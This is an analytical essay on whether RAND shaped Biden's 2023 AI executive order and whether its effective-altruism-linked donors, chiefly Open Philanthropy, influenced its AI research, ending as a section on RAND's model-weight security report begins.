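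Accounts differ on RAND's role in drafting the order. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a major step on AI that the White House was due to take within days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Cruz described a larger role in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited Politico's report that RAND's "senior information scientist" (the title Alstott used in his testimony) and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. He also noted that a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

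The Daily Beast made a stronger claim in a March 2024 article, then changed it. According to the editor's note, the story "has been updated to correct that the RAND Corporation drafted" the order, which could mean either that RAND drafted it or that it did not. The article now says RAND helped to "consult and guide" the order, which suggests that the editors withdrew a claim that RAND drafted it.

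RAND made its fullest public statement in September 2025. A spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers", according to George Magazine's copy of the story.

All of this may be true. A written draft can be a form of the expertise officials asked for, and Matheny, RAND's president, may have left the work to Alstott's team. But the statement leaves out his testimony. Committees had invited him to speak, and he made his own recommendation that Congress use the Defense Production Act to get reports on clusters, training runs and models. Six months later, Biden used the act to get reports on all three.

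The April testimony is stronger evidence that RAND originated the policy than the accounts of the drafting are, but it is not proof, because Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked in Biden's White House and may have been repeating ideas already circulating there. Testifying to Congress is also one of the most open ways to influence a government, since opponents can read the proposal and answer it. RAND's private contribution is harder to judge, because RAND has not said in any detail what the White House requested or what RAND's staff sent back.

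### Senator Cruz's letter

Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee when he wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. In the letter, he repeatedly calls Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, the "AI Czar". He argues that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly section 4, and that this followed from its earlier work with the administration to censor Americans online. He also lists RAND's connections to Anthropic, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy.

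As evidence for the drafting charge, Cruz writes that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a senior RAND official had given Congress. In a footnote, he identifies the official as Alstott and invites the reader to compare the two texts, but he does not compare them himself.

| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| 1. Make owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners had to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. Commerce had to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
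| 2. Make developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them against theft and leaks | Developers above the same figure had to report what protection they had, with no minimum standard |
| 3. Have independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and possibly hold back unsafe ones | Developers had to report their own red-team results. NIST had to write testing guidance and the Energy Department had to build testing tools |
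| 4. Create a "safe harbor" in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Nothing comparable in the reporting rules |
| 5. Make companies that synthesise genes, and makers of the machines, check their customers | Section 4.4 called for a screening framework that included customer checks, binding mainly through the conditions of federal research funding |
| 6. Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length for danger | The same framework covered dangerous sequences, with the same limit on its force |

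Five of Alstott's six recommendations have a counterpart in the order, and the 10²⁶ figure is identical, so Cruz is right that the subjects overlap. But "captures" is too strong, because every counterpart is weaker than what Alstott asked for. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the order's threshold for clusters corresponds to something like 100,000 chips, about ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's.

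The order differs most from RAND's list on the third recommendation, independent assessments, which Biden did not adopt. Alstott compared these assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and a model that failed could have been kept off the market until its developer fixed it. This is close to a licence, which opponents of AI regulation feared most. The omission of the most important item on RAND's list suggests that the White House was not merely copying it.

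Similarity between the texts is also weak evidence of who wrote the order, because Alstott had published his list six weeks earlier and anyone in the White House could have used it. Politico's report of written drafts, if accurate, supports Cruz's case much better than his footnote does.

Cruz also overstates the reach of section 4 when he writes that it let officials monitor all companies "developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". Alstott estimated that the general computing threshold for reporting was several times higher than any AI system had needed up to then. The biological threshold was lower, but most small companies had nothing to report. Because the reporting duties fell on the largest established companies, it is also harder to see how the order protected such companies, as Cruz claims. He would have had a better argument about the future, because a fixed threshold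 covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, and Commerce could change it.

### The censorship charge

Cruz relies on other RAND work for the link to censorship. The Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for research related to misinformation in 2021 and 2022, and a 2023 RAND report discussed tracking false information in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). In April 2024, RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra published a paper on AI-generated falsehoods, which suggested that the government could set requirements for "basic content moderation regimes" or make AI developers liable for content. People who think the government should stay out of such matters have reason to object to that work.

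Cruz's two charges do not fit together, because none of Alstott's six recommendations concerns speech. If the order did copy them, as Cruz maintains, it copied proposals about computing clusters, stolen models, safety tests and synthetic DNA. The closest thing to a provision on speech in the reporting rules is the duty to report tests on influencing "real or virtual events", which would not have obliged a company to remove anything.

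Cruz could have made a narrower complaint. In March 2023 Matheny named large-scale disinformation attacks among the threats from AI and recommended that the government require the AI systems it buys to watermark their output, so that people can identify it as AI-made. The order also defines watermarking and "synthetic content". A critic could fairly argue that rules about labelling AI-made text may grow into rules about what people can write. That is a prediction about later policy, whereas Cruz describes section 4 as already a plan to control speech.

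### What Cruz demanded and what RAND replied

Cruz gave RAND two weeks, until 27 September, to answer five requests, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) summarises. He asked for a detailed explanation of RAND's role in the order. He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, had been hired from the federal government since it was issued, or had been paid by another organisation for their work at RAND. The other three requests were for every federal grant or contract to do with misinformation or AI, a list of meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023, and all documents and research RAND had given the government since January 2021.

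Some of these requests are better than the argument that precedes them. Dated drafts and a list of meetings would show fairly well whether White House officials approached RAND with a plan or RAND approached them. But the last request covers much of what RAND does, and some of that work is classified, so RAND could hardly have complied in two weeks.

It is unclear whether RAND replied to Cruz. As a member of the minority, he could ask RAND for documents but could not force it to produce them. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025, the month President Trump repealed the order.

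RAND has answered the broader accusation through journalists. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News Digital that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI, and that much of its analysis dealt with key parts of Trump's AI Action Plan, including secure data centres and energy. The spokesperson said RAND would help the Trump administration as it had helped others. This is consistent with being a neutral adviser, but it is also what one would expect from an institution that gets most of its money from the government of the day, so it does little to show whether RAND led the Biden administration or followed it in 2023.

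### Critics on the left and the case for outside advice

Cruz's footnotes include an essay by Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society and a critic who wanted almost the opposite of what Cruz wanted. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) appeared two weeks after the order and does not mention RAND. Cruz cites it only for a remark by Harris about threats to humanity and to vulnerable people.

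Chen objects that "AI safety" had become a label for two very different concerns. One group, which he describes as well funded, well connected and partly self-interested, worries about human extinction. The other works on present harms to workers, civil rights and the climate. Politicians like "safety" because it covers both, but Chen thinks it leads to "standards here, reporting requirements there" and leaves AI's business model untouched, with its surveillance and its erosion of workers' power. His precedent comes from *The First Civil Right*, Naomi Murakawa's history of American criminal justice. President Truman framed the protection of Black Americans from mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence", and by Murakawa's account reformers then worked to make police bureaucracy fairer instead of challenging the violence of the state.

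Section 4.2 fits this description well. A company could comply with it fully and do nothing about any of the harms on Chen's list. The rest of the order fits less well since, as Chen acknowledges, it dealt with AI in housing, work and education. His historical parallel shows how a movement can settle for procedure, but he gives no example of a stronger measure that the reporting rules displaced. Others on the left valued what the order had achieved. When Trump repealed it, Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, condemned the decision. The center's press release, *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, drew attention to the order's guidance on people's safety and rights.

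Chen and Cruz both suspected that a group with a stake in the outcome had used talk of catastrophe to set the agenda. Cruz saw the result as government control of AI companies, while Chen saw it as a bureaucracy that would leave those companies' power intact.

Few people outside RAND have publicly defended its help with the order. The nearest thing is Ben Buchanan's defence of a related practice, in which universities and think tanks lend staff to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while at the White House, had used a 1970 law to bring in Buchanan from the Georgetown think tank Matheny had founded. Buchanan replied that Congress passed the law to bring technical academics into government, that Biden and Trump had both used it, and that he had answered only to Biden and senior White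 House staff.

Matheny told senators in 2023 that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in the private sector. Officials who wanted to know how much computing a frontier model takes could ask the companies they meant to regulate, but RAND was an obvious alternative because of its long record of such work.

But the comparison with a secondment is imperfect. During his secondment, Buchanan was a government employee with official duties and ethics rules. A RAND researcher who sends the White House a draft still works for RAND, and if private donors pay for the research, it is harder to say that RAND was only doing what its government client had ordered. Publishing the drafts would remove much of the suspicion, and would do RAND little harm if they contain what its spokesperson says they do.

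### Repeal, and the return of government access

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Fortune (2025) reported that his replacement order, signed that Thursday, called for a new AI action plan within 180 days. The reporting duties had existed for less than fifteen months. In the paper that Cruz attacked, Helmus and Chandra had warned that a new president could overturn the order and had advised Congress to consider legislation.

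Trump had promised a lighter approach, and his advisers considered Biden's policy burdensome, so they would probably have ended it no matter who had drafted it. The repeal is therefore not evidence of whether the reports were useful.

By May 2026 the administration was changing its mind, and Fortune (2026) described it as "on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies". Trump shelved a first draft of a new order on 21 May, reportedly because he worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. That draft would have asked developers to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and the version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence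 Innovation and Security* (2026), kept a classified government review of frontier models.

Access under the new order is voluntary, and the text rules out licensing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted this as a search for "visibility" without requiring formal approval. Alstott had also used the word "visibility" in 2023 to describe what oversight would require. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's. Trump's order goes further in one respect, because it invites companies to hand over the models themselves, whereas Biden's required companies to report on them.

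Days later the government went well beyond an invitation when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called the result effectively a licensing regime. Alstott's list had included letting the government examine a model before release and hold it back. Biden left that out of his order, but it came closer to reality under Trump, who had repealed the order.

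Officials who had campaigned against Biden's rules ended up wanting something like them, which weakens the claim that only effective altruists, or only Democrats, would want the government to look at powerful models early. This change does not show that the evidence RAND's staff offered in 2023 was right. Officials in 2026 faced far more capable models, and the new order opens with measures to protect government networks and critical infrastructure from cyberattack, whereas Alstott had emphasized pandemics. The resemblance also does not show that RAND influenced the second order, since two administrations facing the same shortage of information may well choose the same remedy without a common adviser.

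On the day of the signing, Ruth Whittaker of the centrist think tank Third Way argued that executive orders are the wrong way to regulate AI, complaining that presidents had built up and torn down safeguards for frontier models "multiple times" since 2023 (Third Way, 2026). A statute would have made Congress debate the 10²⁶ threshold and the case for it in public, and RAND's advocates and critics would have had to make their arguments before the rule took effect.

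## The charge that funders shaped RAND's AI work

Senator Cruz wanted to know who else was paying the people at RAND who had worked on Biden's order. RAND and its donors have published enough to answer part of that question, including roughly how much money came from people who fear an AI catastrophe, when it came and on what terms. RAND does not appear to publish the most useful figure, which is the share of its AI centres' budget that this money covers.

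### Open Philanthropy's gifts since 2023

Most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy made the first of a series of gifts to RAND in April 2023, nine months after Matheny became RAND's president. The table compares each gift with RAND's revenue for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, which was $469.7 million according to RAND's *How We're Funded*.

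| Date | Gift | Share of fiscal 2025 revenue | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | 1.2% | Matheny's discretion: training programme, research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | 2.2% | Matheny's discretion: the same, plus RAND's graduate school and a China centre |
| By 2024 | $14 million | 3.0% | Matheny's discretion: biosecurity |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | 0.5% | Matheny's discretion: training programme, research fund |
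| July 2024 | $5 million | 1.1% | Follow-on support |
| Later in 2024 | $6 million | 1.3% | Matheny's discretion: Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | 0.5% | Matheny's discretion: the same uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million | 2.1% | Tests of AI systems, over three years |
| Total | $56 million | 11.9% | |

Open Philanthropy's gifts total about 12 percent of one year's revenue at RAND. But they arrived over three fiscal years, so if revenue was similar in the other two, they made up about 4 percent of RAND's revenue over that period.

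Matheny could spend at least $41 million of this at his discretion. He put the first gift into a technology policy training programme and a fund for research that policymakers could use, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a notice from the couple's foundation. With the October gift he also funded the graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Open Philanthropy filed that gift under risks from advanced AI, though the school and the centre have little to do with losing control of an AI. The person who leads Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics recommended the largest gift, which was for biosecurity and came on the same terms.

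These terms left the choice of projects to Matheny, so the donor could not order a particular study or conclusion. But they also exposed RAND to another kind of pressure. The donor had picked Matheny because it liked his judgment and had given him control of tens of millions of dollars, and he soon had reason to expect another gift within months. He would not have needed instructions to guess what kind of work a funder worried about AI catastrophe would like to see.

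Donors can disclose much more, as an older grant to RAND shows. In 2014 Vermont law required a study of marijuana legalisation, but the state found only $20,000 for it. RAND's lead researcher, Beau Kilmer, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* gives the deadline, the expected contents and the funder's doubts, including that RAND's rates seemed "fairly high" and that the state would have produced some report anyway. The notices for the AI gifts are only a few sentences each, though the smallest of those gifts was more than twenty times as large as the Vermont grant.

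Where Open Philanthropy explains its funding of RAND, its reasons are about Matheny. For the April 2024 gift, it wrote that his work at IARPA, at his Georgetown think tank and in the White House had impressed it, and that RAND could use the money "to great impact". It knew the Georgetown work well because it had paid for almost all of it, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy was continuing to fund a man it trusted as he moved between institutions, which fits an innocent explanation about as well as it fits the charge that funders shaped RAND's AI work.

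The last gift in the table is for Canary, a joint project with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) that the Audacious Project, a group of donors hosted by the conference organisation TED, had raised about $38 million for Canary. About $17 million of that was for METR, which leaves some $21 million, presumably for RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the funder's grant data, lists a $10 million grant from Open Philanthropy to RAND for the same project a year later. This may be part of the $21 million, since another Longterm Wiki page lists $10 million to RAND for Canary through the Audacious Project. If the grants overlap, donors concerned with AI risk gave RAND at least $67 million, and if they don't, $77 million. Either sum is about 5 percent of three years'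 revenue.

RAND's *Canary* credits the Audacious Project, "discretionary research funds" and unnamed partners. It does not mention Open Philanthropy, though some of the discretionary funds may well have come from the foundation, given the terms of its earlier gifts. RAND thanks Open Philanthropy by name elsewhere, so it is hardly hiding the connection, but a reader interested in this one project would have to piece it together.

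### The missing denominator

RAND lists every donor who gave at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025, without the amounts. The list includes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy; Longview and the Stone Effective Giving Fund, which made unrestricted gifts; and Jaan Tallinn and Effektiv Spenden, whose gifts were for particular purposes. It also includes the Gates Foundation, the Charles Koch Foundation, and the late Donald Rumsfeld, a Republican defence secretary, with his wife, Joyce. RAND says it has more than 380 funders, and most have no known position on superintelligence.

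Federal agencies supplied $334.2 million, or 71 percent of the year's revenue. RAND puts contributions at $59.2 million, or 12.6 percent, and income from the private sector at $2.9 million, or 0.6 percent. (The audited accounts give the higher figure of $96.7 million for contributions, perhaps because they count a pledge for several years in full in the year the donor makes it.)

Pressure from a funder would act on the people whose jobs depend on that funder, so the relevant figure is Open Philanthropy's share of the budget of the RAND centres that work on AI. Few institutions would bend their conclusions for 4 percent of their income, but that figure covers all of RAND. Open Philanthropy's money may pay the salary of a researcher who writes about AI and biology, but not that of an economist who studies Medicare.

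The $6 million that Matheny assigned to the Technology and Security Policy Center is 1.3 percent of RAND's revenue, but it could be a much larger share of the centre's budget. With a hypothetical budget of $60 million a year, the gift would cover a tenth of a year's work, and with $12 million, half. RAND's funding page breaks down revenue by source only for RAND as a whole, and the main statement in its accounts separates research spending from management and fundraising without breaking it down by centre. One would need the budgets of CAST, which now includes the centre, and of the AGI centre to say whether Open Philanthropy is one of many supporters there or one they could not do without.

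Another gap in the audited accounts is the name of a large donor. At the end of September 2025, donors had promised RAND about $51 million that they had not yet paid. A single donor accounted for roughly 68 percent of that, or about $35 million, which is more than any gift in the table. The donor could be a health philanthropist or a supporter of the graduate school, and nothing in the accounts connects the pledge with AI. Still, RAND could settle the matter with one sentence, and critics who suspect the funders will not assume that the pledge is unrelated to AI.

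### Trustees, board members and fellows

While running RAND, Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. Cruz treated the seat as current in a September 2024 letter, but Matheny had left at the end of 2023, as VentureBeat reported early in 2024. There was still a conflict of interest, because Matheny was a trustee in October 2023, when Biden signed the order that RAND's staff had advised on and that imposed duties on companies like Anthropic.

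A trustee without shares does not get richer if Anthropic does well, but he takes on responsibility for the company's future and probably feels some loyalty to the people who run it. RAND's statement that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order would resolve the concern if it covers his discussions with the staff who advised on it, but the statement is too short to tell.

Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, sat on the board of OpenAI until November 2023, and critics cite her as a link between RAND and the industry. She lost the seat after she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. That dismissal fits poorly with the claim that RAND does the bidding of AI companies. Her case is better evidence of a shared outlook, since the board's outside members all had EA connections, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also reported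 that Sella Nevo, who now directs CAST, and a RAND colleague had close ties to the EA community.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy has paid the salaries of its AI fellows. In one of his 2024 letters to federal agencies about such placements, Cruz argued that fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". Horizon also had a fellow on the staff of the House Science Committee at about the time the committee's leaders signed the letter that cited RAND's research as an example of weak review. If the fellowships were meant to win favorable treatment for Open Philanthropy's other grantees, they did not do so in that case.

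### Anthropic and its investor

Critics use these facts to support several different charges, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The fullest version of the charge that RAND serves AI companies comes from the political right, in an April 2026 Washington Examiner article on Matheny's time in the White House. On its account, an investor in Anthropic paid for policy staff, and the company got a policy it wanted. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. His foundation was then funding the Georgetown think tank from which Matheny and Ben Buchanan entered government. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep them.

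Each link is accurate as far as anyone has shown, but the chain does not establish much. Many people in both parties wanted to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons, and Buchanan could have held that view whoever paid Georgetown. The Examiner itself concedes that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties do not mean donors dictated their opinions. Matheny's part in the story also ends in June 2022, when he left the White House, before he joined RAND. Extending the story to RAND would require showing that RAND's advice helped Anthropic. But the best-documented advice, Jeff Alstott's 2023 recommendations, would have put independent assessors inside companies like Anthropic and allowed the government to hold back their models.

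Companies themselves pay RAND very little. The list of private-sector clients that paid it $100,000 or more in fiscal 2025 includes Comcast, Genentech and Microsoft's Dutch arm. Microsoft is the only developer of large AI models on the list.

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he gave it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The gift removes the suspicion that he would profit personally, but it does less to remove suspicion about the charity, which has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

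Accelerationists make a more cynical version of the charge. According to Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, holds that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety so that the coming regulations will hurt their competitors. Companies have done this in other industries, so the suspicion is reasonable. Applied to RAND, though, it meets the same objection as Cruz's version, since the 2023 reporting rules applied to the largest companies and spared their smaller competitors.

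The Canary project may prove a stronger reason to worry about the companies' influence than Moskovitz's holdings. Matheny says it will assess frontier systems "while still in development". RAND can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so it will need the goodwill of the companies it evaluates. A researcher who may lose access after a harsh report has a motive to soften it, whether or not any donor is involved. No one has alleged that this has happened.

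### Matheny's 2017 speech

The claim that RAND serves the beliefs of the effective altruism (EA) movement has better evidence, some of it from Matheny himself. In 2017, while he was at IARPA, he told an EA forum that there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions that we should be picking as effective altruists". He said that even fairly junior officials could "wield incredible influence", and that contractors and think tanks offered another way to affect policy. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI agenda*, published in September 2025, quotes the speech alongside an anonymous former Defense Department official's charge that Matheny had set out to "explicitly infiltrate think tanks" and government with EA's gloomy view of AI.

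Six years after the speech, Matheny was running RAND, a think tank that does contract work for the government. He first used Open Philanthropy's money for a programme to train people in technology policy, so he seems to have done what he had said he would do.

It is debatable whether "infiltrate" is the right word. Matheny gave the advice in a speech, and groups from trade unions to conservative law societies urge their members to take public jobs. RAND's spokesperson described his interest as "encouraging talented young people to embrace public service", which is true of the speech but omits that he was addressing young people from one movement. Recruitment would be worse if RAND had preferred applicants because they feared AI or turned others away because they did not. The former official gave no example of this, and RAND publishes nothing about its applicants that would let an outsider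 check.

Anthropic's business rivals dislike effective altruism (EA), partly for commercial reasons. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat that he did not think large language models posed an existential threat, and that EA's habit of quantifying the good one does "ends up in weird places". Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs saw thoughtful attention to responsible use mixed with "less grounded fear-mongering". Neither accused RAND of anything, but their point is that people who share assumptions can mistake their agreement for evidence. A programme that trains people for research backed by the same funder could easily have that effect.

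Mark Beall, who once led AI policy at the Defense Department, says people in government were working on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington", and that anyone who thinks they are being duped is wrong. Beall runs a company that sells AI testing and education to government and takes no philanthropic money, so he has a business interest in the subject but none in defending Open Philanthropy. His remark suggests that officials were often already receptive to RAND's views, though it does not clear RAND of pushing them.

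### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 the suspicion became official rhetoric, if not policy. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a need to "pace" AI development, shares in chip makers and data-centre companies fell. On 14 September President Trump called AI risk a hoax and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. The Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

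The hostility came from an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract with no restrictions on how the military used its AI and Hegseth responded by mocking "defective altruism". Forlini reports that opponents of regulation were using attacks on EA to discredit worry about AI in general. This does not seem to have worked, since 63 percent of Americans said in a Politico poll that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

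The officials whom Forlini and Futrelle quote attack Anthropic or the movement as a whole, and none of them appears to have named RAND. This is a little surprising, because RAND published its strategy for "an uncertain path to superintelligence" on 15 September, the day after Trump's hoax remark, and its president was one of the better-known effective altruists in Washington. Perhaps nobody at the Pentagon thought of RAND, or perhaps its usefulness protected it, since the Pentagon is among its oldest and largest customers.

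The Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of War and other security agencies together supplied $184.9 million, or 39 percent, of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025. Open Philanthropy gave between $12.5 million and $18.5 million that year, depending on whether the $6 million gift fell before or after 1 October 2024. That is at most 4 percent of revenue. Anyone who believes that RAND's conclusions follow its money has to explain why the smaller sum would have had more influence. One possible explanation is that the military pays for studies of logistics and personnel and may fund little of the AI centres' work. Checking this would also require a budget that RAND has not released.

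The left dislikes effective altruism (EA) as much as Hegseth does. Futrelle, writing in *The Nation*, thinks Trump's complaint about doomerism misses EA's worse excesses. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced EA because it justified hoarding their wealth. On the right, Breitbart attributes the movement to "far-left" billionaires with a plan for world government. These critics give incompatible accounts of what EA is for, and a RAND researcher with an EA background could expect abuse from all of them.

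### Present harms

AI ethics scholars and others on the left tend to care less about who funds RAND than about the issues the funding draws attention away from. VentureBeat summarises their complaint as a narrow focus on catastrophe at the expense of "current, measurable AI risks", such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Brian Chen's essay on "AI safety" makes this argument most fully. Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk firm Eurasia Group, argued to VentureBeat that once people take the end of the world seriously, no other danger seems to matter much.

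Bremmer is describing a consequence of the reasoning in Matheny's 2022 interview, where a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction counted as a life's achievement. If extinction risk is measured by the loss of every future person, no amount of discrimination in hiring software will matter as much. Letting that calculation set a research agenda is a problem whether or not one shares Chen's politics.

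But RAND's work on catastrophe could have distracted people only if it took the place of something else. Money is the easier part to check. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, RAND's income from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million, while its research spending rose 19 percent, from $362.8 million to $431.6 million. RAND does not say how much of the increase went to AI, so this is only suggestive, but it looks more like an institution adding research than one replacing old subjects with new ones.

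The charge that RAND drew attention away from other AI issues is harder to answer. A Senate subcommittee that spends an hour hearing RAND on pandemics has one less hour for a witness on facial recognition, and RAND's name makes the invitation more likely. Ethics scholars are probably right that they lost attention this way in 2023. But any successful advocacy takes attention from other causes, and nobody has measured the loss in this case. Comparing the witnesses at AI hearings before and after RAND's centres opened could show who lost seats.

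RAND's own output partly answers the charge. The Fox article cites, as signs of doom-mongering, RAND's warnings on social media that AI would "fundamentally reshape the economics of cybersecurity" and that society was deploying chatbots as "pseudo-therapists". Both are present harms, the kind that critics on the left accuse RAND's funders of drawing attention away from. But the examples come from RAND as a whole, and Chen could reply that a post about chatbots is minor compared with a centre for AGI.

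Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, publicly took a position close to the ethics scholars'. In *Barron's* at the end of 2023, he called the dispute between EA and the accelerationists a distraction for AI policy. He told VentureBeat that neither philosophy was "particularly helpful", that both were a small group's assumptions about how the world is, and that "we know there are very real problems today". The Daily Beast also reported accusations within RAND that it was pushing an EA agenda, but Posard's is the clearest dissent from a named employee.

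He did not accuse RAND itself, however. He said that it valued diversity of thought, including EA's, and that anyone who tried to impose an ideology there would fail, because RAND "is not set up to do that". He made these comments to the press while Matheny was president, which is evidence that RAND does not enforce a single view. It is weaker evidence about the AI centres, where sceptics might never have applied to work.

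### Selection and influence

RAND's formal reply is that its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever the sponsor is. It backs this promise with rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure and review. These are real safeguards, but they are designed for one kind of failure, in which a funder pressures an author to change a result.

In defence of the people it was criticising, the Washington Examiner wrote that donors often support "causes or individuals who already align with them". If so, Open Philanthropy did not need to change anyone's mind, only to find people who were already worried about AI and give them the means to write more.

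This defence is probably correct, but a donor can still shift the balance of opinion at a think tank without altering any of its reports. Suppose that a think tank has ten researchers who study AI, two of whom are alarmed about it. A donor pays it to hire ten more, all of whom happen to be alarmed. Every report may still pass review on its merits, but the alarmed share of researchers has risen from one-fifth to three-fifths. An official who reads the reports as the considered opinion of a neutral institution will conclude that the experts have become more worried, even though none of them has changed their mind. RAND's reviewers would not notice the shift, because they examine one report at a time.

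Whether the money changed RAND's agenda is a separate question from whether it changed a finding. It did change the agenda, by the funder's own account. Open Philanthropy's gifts started a training programme and a research fund and helped to pay for a biosecurity team, and RAND admits in its guide for the public that funders' requests largely drive its choice of topics. Whether this was bad depends on whether the topics deserved the attention. The donors may have been right earlier than others, since the administration that repealed Biden's order now wants to see frontier models before release.

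Showing that money changed a finding would take different evidence, such as a draft that became more alarming after the funder read it, a grant agreement that made the next payment depend on a result, or a study that RAND shelved because it was reassuring. Former employees could supply such evidence, and Cruz invited whistleblowers to contact his office in 2024, but none of the critics discussed here has produced any.

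Within nine months of Open Philanthropy's first gift at Matheny's discretion, RAND published a result that counts against the critics' charge: chatbots had not measurably helped its teams plan a biological attack. Open Philanthropy, with $14 million in RAND's biosecurity work, had more reason than most to hope for the opposite, yet RAND put the finding first. The paper that Brent and McKelvey first posted in June 2025 gives more grounds for suspicion, since it had a more alarming title and a weaker design. But RAND publishes opinions of all sorts in that series, and the paper's weakness doesn't show that a funder influenced it.

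An outsider could test the charge statistically without a leak, though no one seems to have tried. RAND names the funder of each published study, so the outsider could collect its AI publications since 2022, have readers who do not know the funder score each one for how dangerous it makes AI look, and compare the scores of those funded by private donors with those funded by government agencies. The best evidence would be publications by the same author under different funders. The author's prior opinions would be roughly constant, which would separate the funder's influence from the selection of authors who already held those views. There might be too few such publications for a firm answer.

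The campaign of autumn 2026 also provides a rough test of the charge. Until then, RAND's AI donors and its largest customer, the Pentagon, wanted compatible things, or at least the Pentagon had not objected. Now the Pentagon mocks the movement some of those donors come from, and it gives RAND about ten times as much money as they do. If funders bend RAND's conclusions, its reports on AGI should become noticeably calmer over the next couple of years. The reports published since September are too early to test this, because RAND's researchers began them long before then.

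## The report on protecting model weights

Private gifts also paid for the RAND work on AI that companies have taken up most openly, a report on how developers can stop others from stealing their model weights. RAND announced the report on 30 May 2024 in an issue of its newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible thieves into five classes by strength and defines a level of security to match each class. Google and Anthropic have since quoted the levels in their safety policies, and former officials use them to grade companies. If RAND lends credibility to worries about AI, the effect should be visible in the response to this report.

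Jeff Alstott, one of the report's six authors, had urged senators in 2023 to make developers protect their largest models against theft. Matheny, then an Anthropic trustee, co-wrote an interim version of the report that year.

The team focused on weights because a thief who has them can skip nearly all the expense of building a model. By the estimates they cite, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. (They convert this to $0.0065 per word, which should be per thousand words. The slip makes a stolen model look a thousand times dearer to run than it would be, and so understates their own case.)

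### How RAND built the scale

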